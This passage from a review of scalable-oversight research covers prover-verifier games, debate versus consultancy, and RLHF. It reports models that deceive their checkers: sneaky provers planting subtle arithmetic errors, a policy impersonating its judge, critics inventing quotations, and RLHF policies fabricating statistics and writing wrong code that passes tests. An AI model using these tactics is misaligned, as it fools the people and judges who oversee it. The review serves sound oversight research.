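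The mistakes also became subtler. In an early sneaky solution, the prover argued that a question about selling lemonade turned on the meaning of the word "lemonade". Two rounds later, the only mistake in a solution about the cost of painting three rooms was giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons of paint needed from three to four.

The game didn't work for every pair of prover and verifier sizes. With a verifier at a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the prover produced gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can anticipate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they did not tune the settings for every size. Several designs use a frozen copy of the policy as a judge, and that copy would be just as similar to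 the policy.

In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded the prover with the verifier's score alone, as in the reference-free designs. They trained each prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and provers trained against larger verifiers reached higher accuracy before collapsing. This supports Gao and colleagues' untested suggestion that replacing the reward model in stages helps. However, labeling the solutions for each new verifier still requires an answer key.

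### Could people check the solutions?

The verifier stands in for a person, so Kirchner and colleagues gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The researchers randomised who saw which solutions and collected almost 16,000 verdicts.

They first tested a prover trained on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and ended up largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's solutions. The loss was greatest on problems that the prover often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

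By contrast, the contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, even though it solved many more problems. This is good evidence that training a model to write for a small model can help human readers too.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. The contractors spotted fewer of the errors as the rounds went on, as we would expect if tricks that fool a small model also fool people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected it. Practice should have made people better at spotting errors, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could.

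In the same pilot, people's accuracy did not change significantly when the prover trained on the verifier's score alone. The sneaky role and the answer key may therefore both be needed to make solutions easier for people to check, but the pilot was too small to show this.

### Separating solving from explaining

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained on correctness alone, at about 60% compared with 80% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. One possible reason for it is that, under the reward table, a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing earns no more than a wrong one.

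To get around the problem, Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze its weights. A translator rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator gets the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The rounds then run much as before.

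The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7B, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B. These are the accuracies on 1,024 test problems from a version of GSM8K:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained on correctness alone | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly lose any accuracy. The ordinary game did far worse here than in the original experiment, which probably makes the translator's advantage look larger than it is. Kim and Lee say another main cause of the low score may be that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

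The paper reports that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. It did not test whether anyone could check the translations more easily. The method seems to solve the accuracy problem, but the evidence that it makes the translations more legible is weak.

It also gives up on faithfulness in the sense used earlier. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the solver's answer, whether or not it reflects how the solver got there. The method puts no pressure on the solver's own reasoning, so it at least doesn't teach the solver to hide things the way Google's accidental penalty did. But a reader of the translation sees an argument that another model built around a finished answer.

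Wrong answers complicate this design because the translator has to defend them too. When the solver's answer is wrong, Kim and Lee reverse the sign of the reward, so a more convincing translation gets less. But they also give −2 to every translation that scores below its group's average. With four translations per group, the most convincing one gets no less than −1.73, so a translation that makes the solver's mistake obvious still gets the lowest reward.

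### Why one persuader is the weaker arrangement

In all of these games, the verifier reads one solution at a time and has to find the flaw alone. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent who gains by pointing out the flaw. Against the 12.5 km/h solution, the opponent could say that the cyclist spends three hours at 10 km/h and only two at 15, so the speeds don't count equally. A judge who would have missed this error may well recognise it once the opponent explains it.

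Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. Only the debaters and consultants could read the story, but a tool showed the judge which of their quotations were really in the text. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Word limits gave the judge the same amount of argument to read in both setups.

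| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The arithmetic of consultancy explains why a single persuader is a problem. Let w(right) be how often the consultant wins when it argues for the right answer, and w(wrong) how often it wins with the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is then

½ × w(right) + ½ × (1 − w(wrong)) = ½ + ½ × [w(right) − w(wrong)]

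Suppose a consultant is right half the time, and wins 80% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is 65%. If the consultant becomes more persuasive and wins 95% and 85%, accuracy drops to 55%. A consultant that always wins leaves the judge at 50%, the same as guessing. Both of a consultant's win rates can rise together. In a debate they can't, because one side's win is the other's loss. Extra skill on both sides therefore changes the judge's accuracy only if it helps one side more.

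Khan and colleagues tested this by making the models more persuasive, mainly by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that a preference model rated most convincing. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate because the added persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the right answer.

The bracketed term in the formula is the lead of right answers over wrong ones, which also determines how much a policy can learn from a judge's verdicts. The language-model judge's 76% accuracy in debate means that the right answer won 76% of the time and the wrong one 24%, a lead of 52 points. Its 54% accuracy under consultancy implies a lead of only 8 points.

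A policy that trains against a frozen, reference-free judge is in the consultant's position, except that it picks its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also studied this case, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater and consultant. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the consultant, the consultant picked the right answer for 84% of the questions. The judge was about as easily convinced when the consultant picked a wrong answer. A judge like this can be right most of the time and still provide almost no training signal, because it accepts whatever answer the policy already gives.

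In the matching debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. The judge was then much better at noticing a wrong choice but slightly worse when the choice was right, which is probably a good tradeoff for training.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues similarly found that judges failed to get the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. An opponent has a strong incentive to supply those quotations.

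A judge answering alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat than consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. On other tasks the advantage was small or absent, and when the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate. More rounds of debate made no significant difference. Khan and colleagues' large gains thus depend on their set-up, and they say that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could invent a story.

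*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, on code and logic problems, a critic improved a weak judge's verdicts over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a critic can't point out a mistake it doesn't see.

### Debate as a training reward

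Those experiments all used models that were already trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used debate during training, in the experiment where a policy overtook its frozen, weaker judge and began to exploit it. In the debate version, the policy writes a solution and then, as the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The same model is trained in both roles, and the reward doesn't use an answer key.

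Debate raised peak accuracy on held-out problems to 74.7%, about two points above training with the judge alone. This modest gain closes about 45% of the gap to training with an answer key. More importantly, accuracy held steady after the peak instead of falling. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so this stability makes debate more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

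The judge's verdicts also tracked the truth for much longer when training included a critic. Without one, the policy learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, even though its weights were frozen. The impersonation did not appear in training with a critic.

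But the critic is also trained to persuade a judge, and it looks for weaknesses too. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but kept the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that players trained in debate will probably exploit the judge by default unless something restricts them. They describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

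With a weaker judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in under fifty words, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the stronger judge. The replies were poorly argued, with capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematics.

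Other results also suggest limits to debate. A fixed critic, not trained alongside the solver, did no better than no critic. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic with an answer key, it quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but only slowly learned to convince the judge, possibly because the judge was too hard to sway or too noisy. All the training used mathematics problems with checkable final answers, whereas debate is meant for tasks without them.

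### Are people misled in the same way?

A human judge might see through arguments that fool a model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgments supplies the reward. One policy chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. There was too little human feedback on programs, so this policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked code.

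Then 45 people judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per question or ten per program and extra pay for correct verdicts. They could consult the story or run the program. The table shows how often they approved of wrong outputs, counting only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training:

| Reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
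|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely improved. The human evaluators put in as much effort as before, and slightly more on the programs. On the stories, the trained policy made up statistics, picked misleading quotations, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. This looks much like Zhou's result with a model as judge.

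A later critique of the code gives reason to doubt the results on stories. The training code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, though the average story has about 5,000. The critics estimated that the remaining text was insufficient to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check its answers against the text. When the critics re-ran the original set-up with the general reward model, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

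They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to above 70%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories off again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Truncation explains why the policy couldn't learn the task, but the newer model or the changed prompts also helped remove the exploitation.

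Wen and colleagues replied that a flawed reward was part of the design. They had not prompted, trained or rewarded the policy to deceive people, and they hid the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long text either. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software. They agree that whether such a set-up counts as intentional is a matter of degree. Their account of their intentions is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that an ordinary RLHF pipeline produced the effect, because a developer would normally let a policy read the text it has to answer questions about.

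A narrower finding survives the criticism. The critics did not repeat the tests with people, and nobody disputes that people approved more of the trained policies' wrong answers. The story experiments show that when neither the policy nor its judge can find the truth, the policy learns to sound right, to human readers as well as to the reward model. The criticism weakens the programming result less. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect and did not re-run the experiment. However, only ten people judged the programs.

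Debate seems to protect people better than consultancy does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Consultants tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 human judges on obscure scientific topics, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50% (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, which would make the final gap of 9 points only slightly larger than its standard error. The debate group also started well below chance,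 so some of its rise could be a drift back towards 50%. The main reason to believe the result is that its direction agrees with the earlier studies.

Language-model judges were less consistent. Without planted beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be chance. Panels of three to seven models were not significantly better than single models. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up their initial answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Results from human judges therefore may not hold for the model judges that supply rewards.

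### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Labels | What the judge must be able to do | Opponent | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before judging | None, apart from a sample to test the judge | Solve the problem | None | The judge's own solution |
| Near-empty replies as negative examples | None for the added replies | Compare an answer with a reference | None | Fine-tuning the judge once |
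| Prover–verifier game | An answer for every training problem | Learn to spot flaws | Sneaky prover | A new verifier and prover every round |
| Decoupled game | An answer for every training problem | Learn to spot flaws | Sneaky translator | The same, plus a solver |
| Debate training | None | Follow an argument about the problem | Critic that trains with the solver | Critiques, and more training steps |

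A developer who has answers to every training problem can already reward correctness, so a prover–verifier game is worth running only if people or weaker models will need to check the solutions. A verifier trained on problems with known answers might also be able to judge solutions to problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope for this but did not test it, and they trained on a single set of school problems.

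When there are no reference answers, training needs either a judge that can solve the problem or an opponent that can expose errors in a solution. Having the judge answer first takes less compute, but it fails when the judge can't find the answer. Debate can help a judge that is weaker than the policy, and it is so far the only method with a training result showing this without labels. But it needs a critic that sees more than the judge does, and rules that stop the critic from winning without exposing real errors. If one policy plays both roles, the critic improves along with the solver, but mistakes that neither role can detect remain.
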